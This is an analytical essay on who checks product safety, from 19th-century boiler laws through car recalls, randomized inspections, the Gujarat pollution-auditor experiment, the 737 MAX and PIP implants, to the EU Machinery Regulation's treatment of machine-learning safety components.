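Congress first regulated boilers on steamboats, starting in 1838, and tightened the rules in 1852. The steamboat Sultana was already subject to federal inspection when its boilers exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,800 people. One of the boilers had been hastily patched, and the boat was carrying several times its legal number of passengers.

The turning point for factory boilers came in Massachusetts. An explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in March 1905, and another shoe factory had an explosion the following year. The state adopted boiler rules in 1907. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes the rules as a brief document that limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for plugs and rivets.

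ASME produced the first edition of its boiler code in 1914. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. The code became law only as individual states adopted it over several decades. In 1919 the chief inspectors of states and cities formed a National Board to make their requirements more uniform. Many states also accepted inspections by insurers' qualified staff, so the law did more to make an existing private practice compulsory than to replace it.

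### Machines

Governments were the first to regulate machines. In 1844 the British Parliament required owners of textile mills to fence dangerous shafts and gears. Mill owners formed an association in 1855 to fight the rule, and Parliament relaxed it a year later. Massachusetts passed the first American law on machine guards in 1877. Such laws covered particular hazards but left most injured workers without compensation.

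Until 1884, an injured factory worker in Germany had to prove that the employer or a manager was at fault to get compensation. That year, the Accident Insurance Act made the employers in each industry join a mutual insurer, which compensated workers regardless of fault. In return, workers gave up most of their right to sue the employer. The insurers could write safety rules, inspect their members' factories and charge more to the more dangerous businesses. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who introduced the system, had resisted stronger factory inspection by the state.

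An insurer that pays for injuries has a reason to find out which machine guards work. Because all the employers in an industry share the cost, the insurer can also fund research that no single company would pay for. The German accident insurers still fund such research. Their research institute produced the ISO 13849 guide and the SISTEMA program, both of which machine builders use.

American states began to adopt workers' compensation in earnest in 1911, and most had it within a decade. Its effect on accidents depended on the workplace. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence suits with compensation, but the economic historian Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. A likely reason is that making someone pay for accidents helps most when that person controls the hazard. A factory owner could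 put a guard on a machine, but a mine owner could hardly supervise miners who worked in small groups far underground.

The insurers had power mainly over the employers who used the machines, and only indirectly over the companies that built them. This may be one reason most machine builders still certify their own work, even though the system around them has many inspectors.

### Aircraft

In the early 1920s American aviation carried few passengers, although pilots died often. Aviation companies' main problem was that hardly anyone trusted them. According to the Coolidge Foundation, the new airlines faced a sceptical public, poor aircraft and a lack of airports, and could not get liability insurance. Boiler insurers had decades of explosions to learn from, but nobody had comparable records for aircraft, so no insurer could inspect them on a large scale.

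People with commercial interests in air transport pushed for federal safety standards, according to *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the Federal Aviation Administration. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, joked that aviation was the only industry that wanted regulation. In 1925 a board appointed by President Calvin Coolidge recommended federal inspection and certification of aircraft, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*.

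Economists later described the aviation industry's problem as hidden quality. Passengers can't tell a sound aircraft from a dangerous one, so a careful company can't charge more for its care, and one careless company's crash frightens every company's customers. A government certificate lets the careful company prove its quality. Certification also removes competitors. The new rules helped drive out of business many travelling stunt pilots who flew cheap surplus aircraft from the First World War. This history fits well with both Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit and the view that passengers needed protection.

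The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for both fostering air commerce and rating aircraft "as to their airworthiness". If the first application for an aircraft came more than eight months after the Act passed, the Secretary could demand full details of its design, the calculations behind it, the materials and the methods of construction. This allowed the government to check the engineering, as well as test the finished aircraft, before the aircraft was used.

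The Act also let the Secretary accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, so delegation was part of American aircraft certification from the beginning. The government had few aviation engineers and little choice but to rely on the companies' engineers.

### Why American carmakers certify their own cars

*As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain* (Claybrook, 2006) reports that traffic accidents were killing almost 50,000 Americans a year by 1966. Victims and their families bore much of the cost, drivers paid much of the rest through insurance, and carmakers paid very little. That year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Evans v. General Motors* that a carmaker had no duty to design a car that protected people in a collision. Other courts began to take the opposite view in 1968.

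Car insurers had less power than boiler insurers. They sold policies to drivers, who hadn't designed the car, and an insurer that persuaded a carmaker to improve a design would have shared the benefit with all its competitors. The demand for proof came instead from Congress and campaigners such as Ralph Nader. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff produced 1,600 pages of testimony, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Time reported that the industry offered to police itself, but most senators found this unsatisfactory. The final law was much stricter than the administration's draft and passed both houses with no votes against it.

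The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* requires manufacturers to certify their cars, but it does not explain why the government shouldn't approve them first, so the reasons must partly be inferred. Rothberg's *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (1976) shows that the House committee did not want officials to take over design and manufacturing. The committee compared the new standards to a building code, which specifies how much weight a wall must carry and lets the builder choose the materials. The comparison is a better argument for freedom of design than for self-certification, since a city usually checks a builder's plans before work starts.

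Time was also short, because Congress wanted an agency that did not yet exist to issue the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the president signed the law. The Act required the agency to base them on existing standards. The agency would have needed a large technical staff immediately to approve every new model as well.

The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* gives two reasons why aviation differs from the car industry. Aircraft cost far more to develop than cars, and their systems must keep working in flight. The FAA certifies only a handful of new aircraft types each year, but the work occupies specialists in more than two dozen offices. These reasons make sense of the difference, though they don't show what Congress was thinking in 1966.

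Cost and practicality can't be the whole explanation, because Germany had been approving types of car since the 1930s. American law relied more on the courts. Under the Act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. This liability mattered more than the fines, which were $1,000 per car, capped at $400,000 for a related series of violations. For a defective run of 200,000 cars, the fine came to $2 a car.

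Each system has since become hard to leave because it relies on institutions already in place, which are approval authorities and testing companies in Europe and courts and lawyers in the United States. A review for the European Commission found no support for adopting American self-certification, which people expected to require many more checks after sale and lead to more lawsuits and higher insurance costs.

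### From new rules to recalls

Congress expected the new agency, NHTSA, to work mainly by writing standards, including some that would force carmakers to develop technology they would not otherwise have pursued. It gave little thought to recalls. By the mid-1980s, however, the agency had largely stopped writing important standards and was concentrating on recalls. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst mostly blame the courts for this change. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), they report that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978.

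The Act had made such cases easy to bring. A company could challenge a standard within 60 days, before anyone had tried to comply with it, and the Act required each standard to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a court rejected most of a rule requiring airbags or other automatic protection because the test method was not objective enough. In *PACCAR v. NHTSA* (1978), another court overturned the requirement for antilock brakes on trucks. Courts also wanted real-world evidence that a technology worked, but the agency could get little of it when few companies had installed the technology.

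American car regulators must be able to measure safety for legal as well as practical reasons. Congress told the agency to write objective standards, and the courts enforced that strictly. A rule about how carefully a company develops its software would be much harder to defend in court than one about stopping distances.

The same courts made recalls easy. In cases from 1975 to 1978 over wheels, steering parts and windscreen wipers, they ruled that the government had to show only that a part that mattered for safety had failed more than a trivial number of times. It did not have to explain the failures or show that they had injured anyone. Failures caused by overloading could also count if the maker should have foreseen the overloading. These rulings helped little in the Toyota case, where investigators had no broken part to show.

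Public anger pushed in the same direction. The *Chrysler* decision left in place an alternative to airbags, a device that stopped the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned any such requirement, although supporters estimated that the devices could save 10,000 lives a year. The same law required manufacturers to repair recalled cars for free and gave the agency stronger powers to investigate. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

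It is doubtful that this made driving safer. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, investigators attributed only 130, or 2.4 percent, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance. Mashaw and Harfst cite a statistical model by the economists Bae and Benitez-Silva in which recalling a type of car reduced its accidents by about 10 percent. But a recall usually can't protect people in crashes caused by drivers, as a standard can.

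Coglianese disputed this history before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He argued that NHTSA kept issuing many rules, and that its defeats or victories in court did not cause recalls to rise. He did find that the average number of final rule documents fell from 49 a year in 1967 to 1976 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules achieved little. Seven standards dating from the early 1970s or before account for 97.5 percent of the lives that NHTSA credited its standards with saving in 2002.

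The decline in important rules after the mid-1970s therefore seems real. Its cause is less certain, because the courts, Congress and later the Reagan administration all discouraged new rules. In their 1990 book, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst reject industry pressure as the main cause. But the industry did oppose even minor rules. A safety campaigner told Congress that one executive had described this opposition as a way to keep the agency from getting to the major ones.

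### Who paid and who could insist

| | Who bore the losses | Who first demanded proof or protection | Important early laws | Who does much of the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Workers; owners and their insurers | Insurers | US steamboats, 1838; Massachusetts factories, 1907 | Insurers and state inspectors |
| Machines | Workers; in Germany, employers' insurers from 1885 | Lawmakers, then insurers | Britain, 1844; Germany, 1884 | Makers, with inspectors in the workplace |
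| Aircraft | Pilots, passengers and airlines | The industry | United States, 1926 | The authority and makers' own staff |
| Cars | Victims and drivers' insurers | Campaigners and Congress | United States, 1966 | Makers, with government tests after sale |

Private demand for proof of safety was strongest where an organisation lost money from accidents and could refuse to do business without an inspection, as boiler insurers could. Airlines also lost money when frightened passengers stayed away, but they needed the government to make the proof credible. The cost of car accidents was spread over millions of people who had no access to the cars' designs.

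The comparison supports the explanation based on liability and insurance, though insurance seems to require that the insurer have enough data on past losses to set a price and that the customer control the hazard. Boilers met both conditions. Early aircraft did not meet the first, and cars did not meet the second because insured drivers could do little about their design.

### Are safety rules written after deaths?

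Safety rules are often written after fatal accidents. Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules after the Brockton explosion, and aviation has many similar cases. Congress created the agency that became the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people.

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of how lawmakers respond. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and within a year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Nearly 40,000 Americans died on the roads the same year. By the National Safety Council's count, the country reached its millionth road death in 1951, when it still had no general federal law on car safety, and the law Congress eventually passed did not require cars to be approved before sale.

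Some rules also came before the deaths they were meant to prevent. Congress required licences for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, though Hiroshima had already made people fear the technology. Rothberg describes a smaller example from 1963, when demand for seat belts was growing and Congress set minimum standards because it feared that companies would sell badly made ones. The 1926 aviation law is a mixed case, because it passed after pilots had been dying for years but before most Americans had ever flown.

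Histories that begin with a famous disaster make the saying look truer than it is. Suppose a country has 200 serious accidents in a century, and 20 of them lead to a new law within five years. Historians of regulation will write about those 20 and leave out the other 180, so in their accounts a law will follow every disaster. To find out whether disasters cause laws, a researcher would need to count all 200 accidents, and also the laws passed in periods without a disaster. If one quiet five-year period in ten also produced a law, the rate would be the same as after an accident, and the disasters would have made no difference.

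Frequent accidents make it harder to tell whether a particular disaster prompted a law. There were 170 boiler explosions in 1880, so a law passed on any day that year would have come about two days after the latest explosion. The Hartford insurer opened the year after the Sultana disaster, but its history goes back to the Polytechnic Club, which had been meeting since 1857.

The four industries compared here have the same bias, since all of them ended up with substantial safety rules. A better test is to compare places that faced the same accidents and acted differently. Engineers all over the United States read about Brockton. Massachusetts had boiler rules within about two years and Ohio by 1911, but some other states whose factories used much the same boilers took decades.

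## Trials and natural experiments on outside checking

The Hartford boiler insurer's records can't show whether its inspections prevented explosions, because the company chose which boilers to cover. Studies of government inspections have a similar problem, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, and many such workplaces would improve after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that comparing inspected sites with others can give highly inaccurate results, even after statistical adjustment. Choosing which sites to inspect at random avoids this problem.

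### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some of the sites it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar sites that were eligible but not selected.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected companies had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, although a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

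The cost of injuries fell by more than their number, which suggests that the inspections prevented some serious injuries. If employers had only discouraged claims, mostly minor claims should have disappeared, and the number should have fallen by more than the cost. The cost figure is less certain than the injury figure because a few expensive claims can change it a lot.

These inspectors worked for the state, which could fine the companies they visited. Companies that need a certificate usually hire the checker themselves.

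### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 of these plants.

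Under the system's existing safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

To find the true pollution levels, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely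 reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

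False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to around 5 in every 100 readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting better auditors.

The plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a reading was over ten times the limit.

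The size of the effect depends partly on a few extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to believe those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks, for example, can simply keep the extra money. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, brought benefits of $7,300. They also warn that the effects might weaken if the engineers who did the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

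### How far the results apply to products

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but they believe all markets for outside audits have the same conflict of interest. A product certifier that a manufacturer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. A large testing company's need to protect its reputation should help, but the researchers note that in the United States, even audit markets dominated by a few large firms have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

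Rechecking is harder to copy. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days after the auditor did, but someone who reassesses the safety case for a pedestrian-detection system has to repeat a series of judgements, and two honest assessors may disagree. Rechecks should work best where certification produces a measurement, such as a stopping distance, or where an inspector can compare a product with its approved design.

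California's trial would also be difficult to repeat for most certified products because they fail too rarely. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of events each group needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent reduction is approximately:

2 × (2.8 ÷ ln 0.91)² ≈ 1,800

The 2.8 comes from that 80 percent chance and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At the highest failure rate allowed under PL d, the welding cell's safety stop fails dangerously about once in 260 years. With 10,000 such cells in each group, the trial would take about 47 years, and most of the failures counted would injure nobody.

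Both trials covered workplaces that were already operating, so neither shows what approval before sale achieves. They are more relevant to checks on products already on the market. NHTSA's compliance tests resemble the Gujarat reform, since the agency buys the cars from dealers and pays the laboratories itself.

### The press rule that no one could use

A mechanical power press stamps parts out of metal. Under US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules, the operator starts each stroke with two palm buttons or a foot control. With presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI), a light curtain instead starts the press as soon as the operator's hands are out of the danger zone, and stops it if a hand returns during the stroke.

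OSHA's 1971 press standard prohibited presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI). In 1988 the agency allowed it, provided that an OSHA-approved outside organisation validated each system at installation and every year afterwards. Industry and unions had both recommended this condition, and Germany and Sweden had similar arrangements. OSHA expected PSDI to raise productivity by an average of 24 percent per press and save industry at least $100 million a year. It also planned to check the validators, and an appendix to the standard allowed it to inspect their facilities when they applied for recognition.

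Fifteen years later, OSHA (2004) reviewed the rule and found that no organisation had completed an application, though two had briefly shown interest. The only company legally using PSDI on mechanical presses was Interlake Stamping in Ohio, which had held a special exemption since 1976.

OSHA interviewed eight people from industry and unions about what had gone wrong. Those from industry all gave the same reasons.

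1. The validator had to confirm that no single failure could injure anyone. A mechanical press has one brake, one clutch and one transmission, so nobody could honestly confirm this.
2. If a worker was injured, the validator could share the manufacturer's liability, and injured workers quite often sued manufacturers.
3. Testing organisations usually test one kind of product against one standard. This rule required them to assess the press, the sensor, the controls and the installation together.

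All eight served on the committees responsible for the industry's own press standards, and the 2001 edition of the standard for mechanical presses allowed PSDI without outside validation, so they had an interest in blaming OSHA's condition. Their technical objection is still convincing. ISO 13849 avoids the same difficulty by letting designers rule out some faults as too improbable.

OSHA asked for proof that nobody could produce, so the condition became, in effect, a ban. The rule is therefore a counterexample to the idea that an industry can ask only for proof that somebody is able to produce. Liability gives manufacturers a reason to collect evidence, but here it discouraged the organisations that would have checked that evidence.

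Some workers may have lost fingers because of the ban. Employers reported 774 accidents on mechanical presses from 1995 to 2000, including 384 amputations. The most common recorded cause was a bypassed safeguard, followed by an accidental start of the press. A press with PSDI should not start while a hand is inside. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, told OSHA that PSDI could reduce injuries and that certification does nothing to prevent human error.

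There is little direct evidence about PSDI's safety. Interlake reported no injuries with it in 26 years. NIOSH put the amputation rate among press workers at 6 to 7 per 1,000, apparently per year. At that rate, a workshop with ten press operators would average fewer than two amputations in 26 years, so having none could be luck. OSHA said it had no information to estimate how much protection PSDI would add.

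There is a reason to demand more validation of a light curtain that starts a press than of one that only stops it. An operator who starts the press with two palm buttons has both hands outside the danger zone when the stroke begins, even if the curtain has failed. With presence-sensing device initiation (PSDI), where the curtain also starts the press, the operator depends on the curtain at every stroke. An Illinois state agency argued, however, that stopping a press was more critical than starting it, and pointed out that employers could already use light curtains to stop a press without outside validation.

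OSHA decided in 2004 to replace its press standard with the industry's version or something similar, but it has not done so. OSHA (2007) reported there was still no validator, and OSHA (2021) asked the public again whether to update the standard. In September 2025, the agency was still renewing its approval for the paperwork the PSDI rule requires, according to a list of notices on its website.

According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the government's July 2026 plans limit the update to ending the duty to report press injuries. The government considers this reporting a burden that does little to reduce injuries. In its 2004 review, OSHA described the reports as its only source of data specifically on mechanical press injuries. Without them, it would be even harder to learn what the validation rule has cost or prevented.

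European factories had used PSDI for decades by 1988, including in countries where the government certified the equipment. Outside checking therefore doesn't have to keep a technology out of use. Whether it does depends largely on what the checker must sign and who pays if the checker is wrong.

### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of checking its aircraft. From 2009, a unit inside the company, whose members Boeing chose and paid, could approve designs on the agency's behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee later made public, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

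The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in total.

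The FAA's engineers had seen an early version of MCAS, which could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed. After test flights in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low speeds. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change, and the agency left approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's unit. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

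Boeing's main error was to assume that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated the failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". With a catastrophic rating, Boeing could not have let the system depend on a single sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone, without the several alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Certification was less strict because of an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested in realistic conditions.

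In January 2020, an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Transportation defended the system of delegating certification checks to manufacturers' employees. Delegation dates from the 1926 aviation law, and flying became far safer over the following decades. One disastrous design therefore doesn't prove that these employees are generally worse checkers than officials, but officials can't question an assumption about a design they haven't seen.

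The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those employees' work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features, but Boeing still employs the people who act for the FAA at the company.

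### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. European law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, for this. From about 2001, PIP filled many of them with a cheaper industrial silicone that it had not declared. About 300,000 women received PIP implants. A British government review in 2012 found that they were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

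TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system, and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the undeclared silicone. The auditors did not test any implants or examine the company's business records. PIP bought far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold, so comparing its invoices with its sales could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

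TÜV Rheinland may have done everything the law clearly required. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed about whether the company had been negligent, and a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that it had.

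PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland's auditors, so its payments to the firm don't prove that they were lenient. But a manufacturer that can choose its auditor has little reason to pick one that arrives without warning and asks for invoices. The FDA, which PIP did not pay, had been more critical. After inspecting PIP's factory in 2000 because of its saline implants, it sent the company a warning letter about serious manufacturing problems.

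In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits, test samples and compare the materials a company buys with the products it makes. It also had experts from other countries help assess the notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years and limits how long one person can lead a company's audits. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, but it still chooses and pays its notified body.

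### Who picks, pays and checks the checker

| Case | Who picked and paid the checker? | What could the checker see? | Did anyone check the checker? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California inspections | The state | The workplace itself | Federal OSHA monitors the state agency | 9% fewer injuries |
| Gujarat, existing system | The plant | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | Rarely in practice | About 29 false reports of compliance per 100 readings |
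| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers picked; a central fund paid | The same | Engineers rechecked 20% of readings | About 5 false reports per 100 |
| American press rule | The employer would have paid | The press, sensor, controls and installation | OSHA would have | No validator came forward |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing's unit had the design; the FAA had an outdated description | The FAA, with limited involvement | Two crashes |
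| PIP implants | PIP | Documents, and the factory on announced visits | German authorities, with little effect | Years of undetected fraud |

In Gujarat, auditors had the same access to plants in both groups, so the improvement came from changes in their incentives and supervision. Changing who paid would not have been enough for the 737 MAX, because even the FAA's own engineers, whom Boeing did not pay, could not assess a version of MCAS they didn't know about. Better access might have exposed PIP's fraud even with PIP paying the auditor.

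These two cases can't show how often outside checks fail, and neither can the disasters in histories of regulation. Nobody counts the dangerous designs that companies dropped because they expected an assessor to reject them.

Despite the Gujarat results, reformers rarely stop companies from choosing their own checkers. After the MAX and PIP disasters, lawmakers increased supervision and access but still had manufacturers pay the checkers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to prevent AI developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and call for research into other ways of paying auditors.

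Letting companies choose their own assessors has practical advantages. An assessor may need months to understand an aircraft or a surgical robot, and few people may be qualified to assess it. A randomly assigned assessor might know less about the product than the one the company would have hired. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would save some of that work but also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

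## Rules for AI built into machines, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

Three companies could train much the same neural network to recognise people and build it into a factory robot, a driverless taxi and a robot vacuum cleaner. In the EU, the robot's maker may need an outside assessor from 20 January 2027, depending on how authorities interpret one phrase in a new law. The taxi's maker needs approval from a public authority in Europe but no federal approval in the United States. The vacuum cleaner's maker can usually declare compliance itself. Aircraft makers face tighter limits, because Europe's aviation guidance covers only networks that stop learning before approval. American makers of medical devices can get permission in advance to retrain their networks.

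### The AI Act's two lists of products

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if EU law requires an outside assessment of the product and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The company must then manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust enough. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the product in use and report serious incidents.

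An annex to the Act divides the EU's product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. The duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Very little of the Act applies directly to products in Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each industry's own law. Machinery was in Section A until 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B.

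### Who must assess a machine that learns

The European Union's law for machine builders is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sorts products into three groups.

- For products in Part A of its first annex, a notified body must always carry out the assessment.
- For products in Part B, makers may certify their own work if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. Part B includes metal presses and devices that detect people, such as the welding cell's scanner.
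- Makers of everything else certify their own work.

Four of the six entries in Part A are mechanical products, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body examines only the built-in system and leaves the rest to the builder.

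The regulation also sets criteria for moving products between the groups. The European Commission first considers how bad an injury could be, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed and whether they could avoid it. A product with a serious inherent risk goes into Part A if it meets at least one of these conditions: no suitable standards exist, similar serious accidents keep happening, companies keep misapplying the standards, or the methods for assessing a new technology's risk are uncertain. If it meets none of them, it goes into Part B.

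Severity and exposure therefore determine whether a product is listed, and the lack of an agreed method for assessing it can make an independent assessment compulsory. The assessor must then work without such a method, which complicates the idea that an industry asks only for proof that somebody can produce.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, while it processes training data. Developers of a safety system would normally fix the weights before selling it, so that every unit behaves the same way. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed weights. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a network with fixed weights has "self-evolving behaviour".

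The plain wording favours a narrow reading, in which only systems that keep learning after sale count. Another part of the regulation supports this reading, because it requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve.

Intertek favours a broader, "capability-based" reading that doesn't depend only on when the learning takes place. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit if more of them were compulsory. But the regulation also offers support for the broad reading. Its preamble justifies the outside check by citing features such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. The narrow reading would also mean that the two entries cover almost nothing. The regulation prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during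 a learning phase, if they could create a hazard. Few companies will want to sell a safety function that rewrites itself under that condition.

Several industry associations asked for the outside assessments to start at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide to the regulation had answered the question. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed this. It called the regulation clear enough already and pointed out that nobody knew when the guide would be ready. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), guidance on AI was still pending in April 2026, and the guide will not be binding. Only a court can settle the meaning of the phrase.

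How much depends on the answer varies with how the company sells its detector.

| Frozen network that detects people | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body | Notified body until suitable standards exist, then the maker may self-certify |
| Built into a forklift by the forklift's own maker | Notified body, for that system only | The maker alone |

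A separate detector needs an outside assessment under either reading for now, because it would otherwise fall into Part B and no machinery standard yet covers the AI inside it. Forklifts appear in neither part of the annex, so on the narrow reading the maker of a forklift with a built-in detector could train the network, test it and sign the declaration without an outside assessment.

### Why machinery left the AI Act

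The omnibus moves machinery on the grounds that the two laws overlap. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the double assessment that manufacturers wanted to avoid. A company could have had to assess a vision system under the AI Act, then again as part of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. For a small builder that makes only a few machines of each design, the second set of documents could add a good deal to the cost of each machine.

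Another part of the omnibus's preamble weakens this argument a little. It states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them", and lists provisions that let companies combine the risk and quality management required under both. Overlap would plausibly add costs, but nobody had yet measured them because the AI Act's duties for products had not begun to apply.

The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, ensure a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period.

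### Is there a gap in protection?

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the trade union confederation think the move leaves workers exposed. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), they imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. The system fails to detect a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act.

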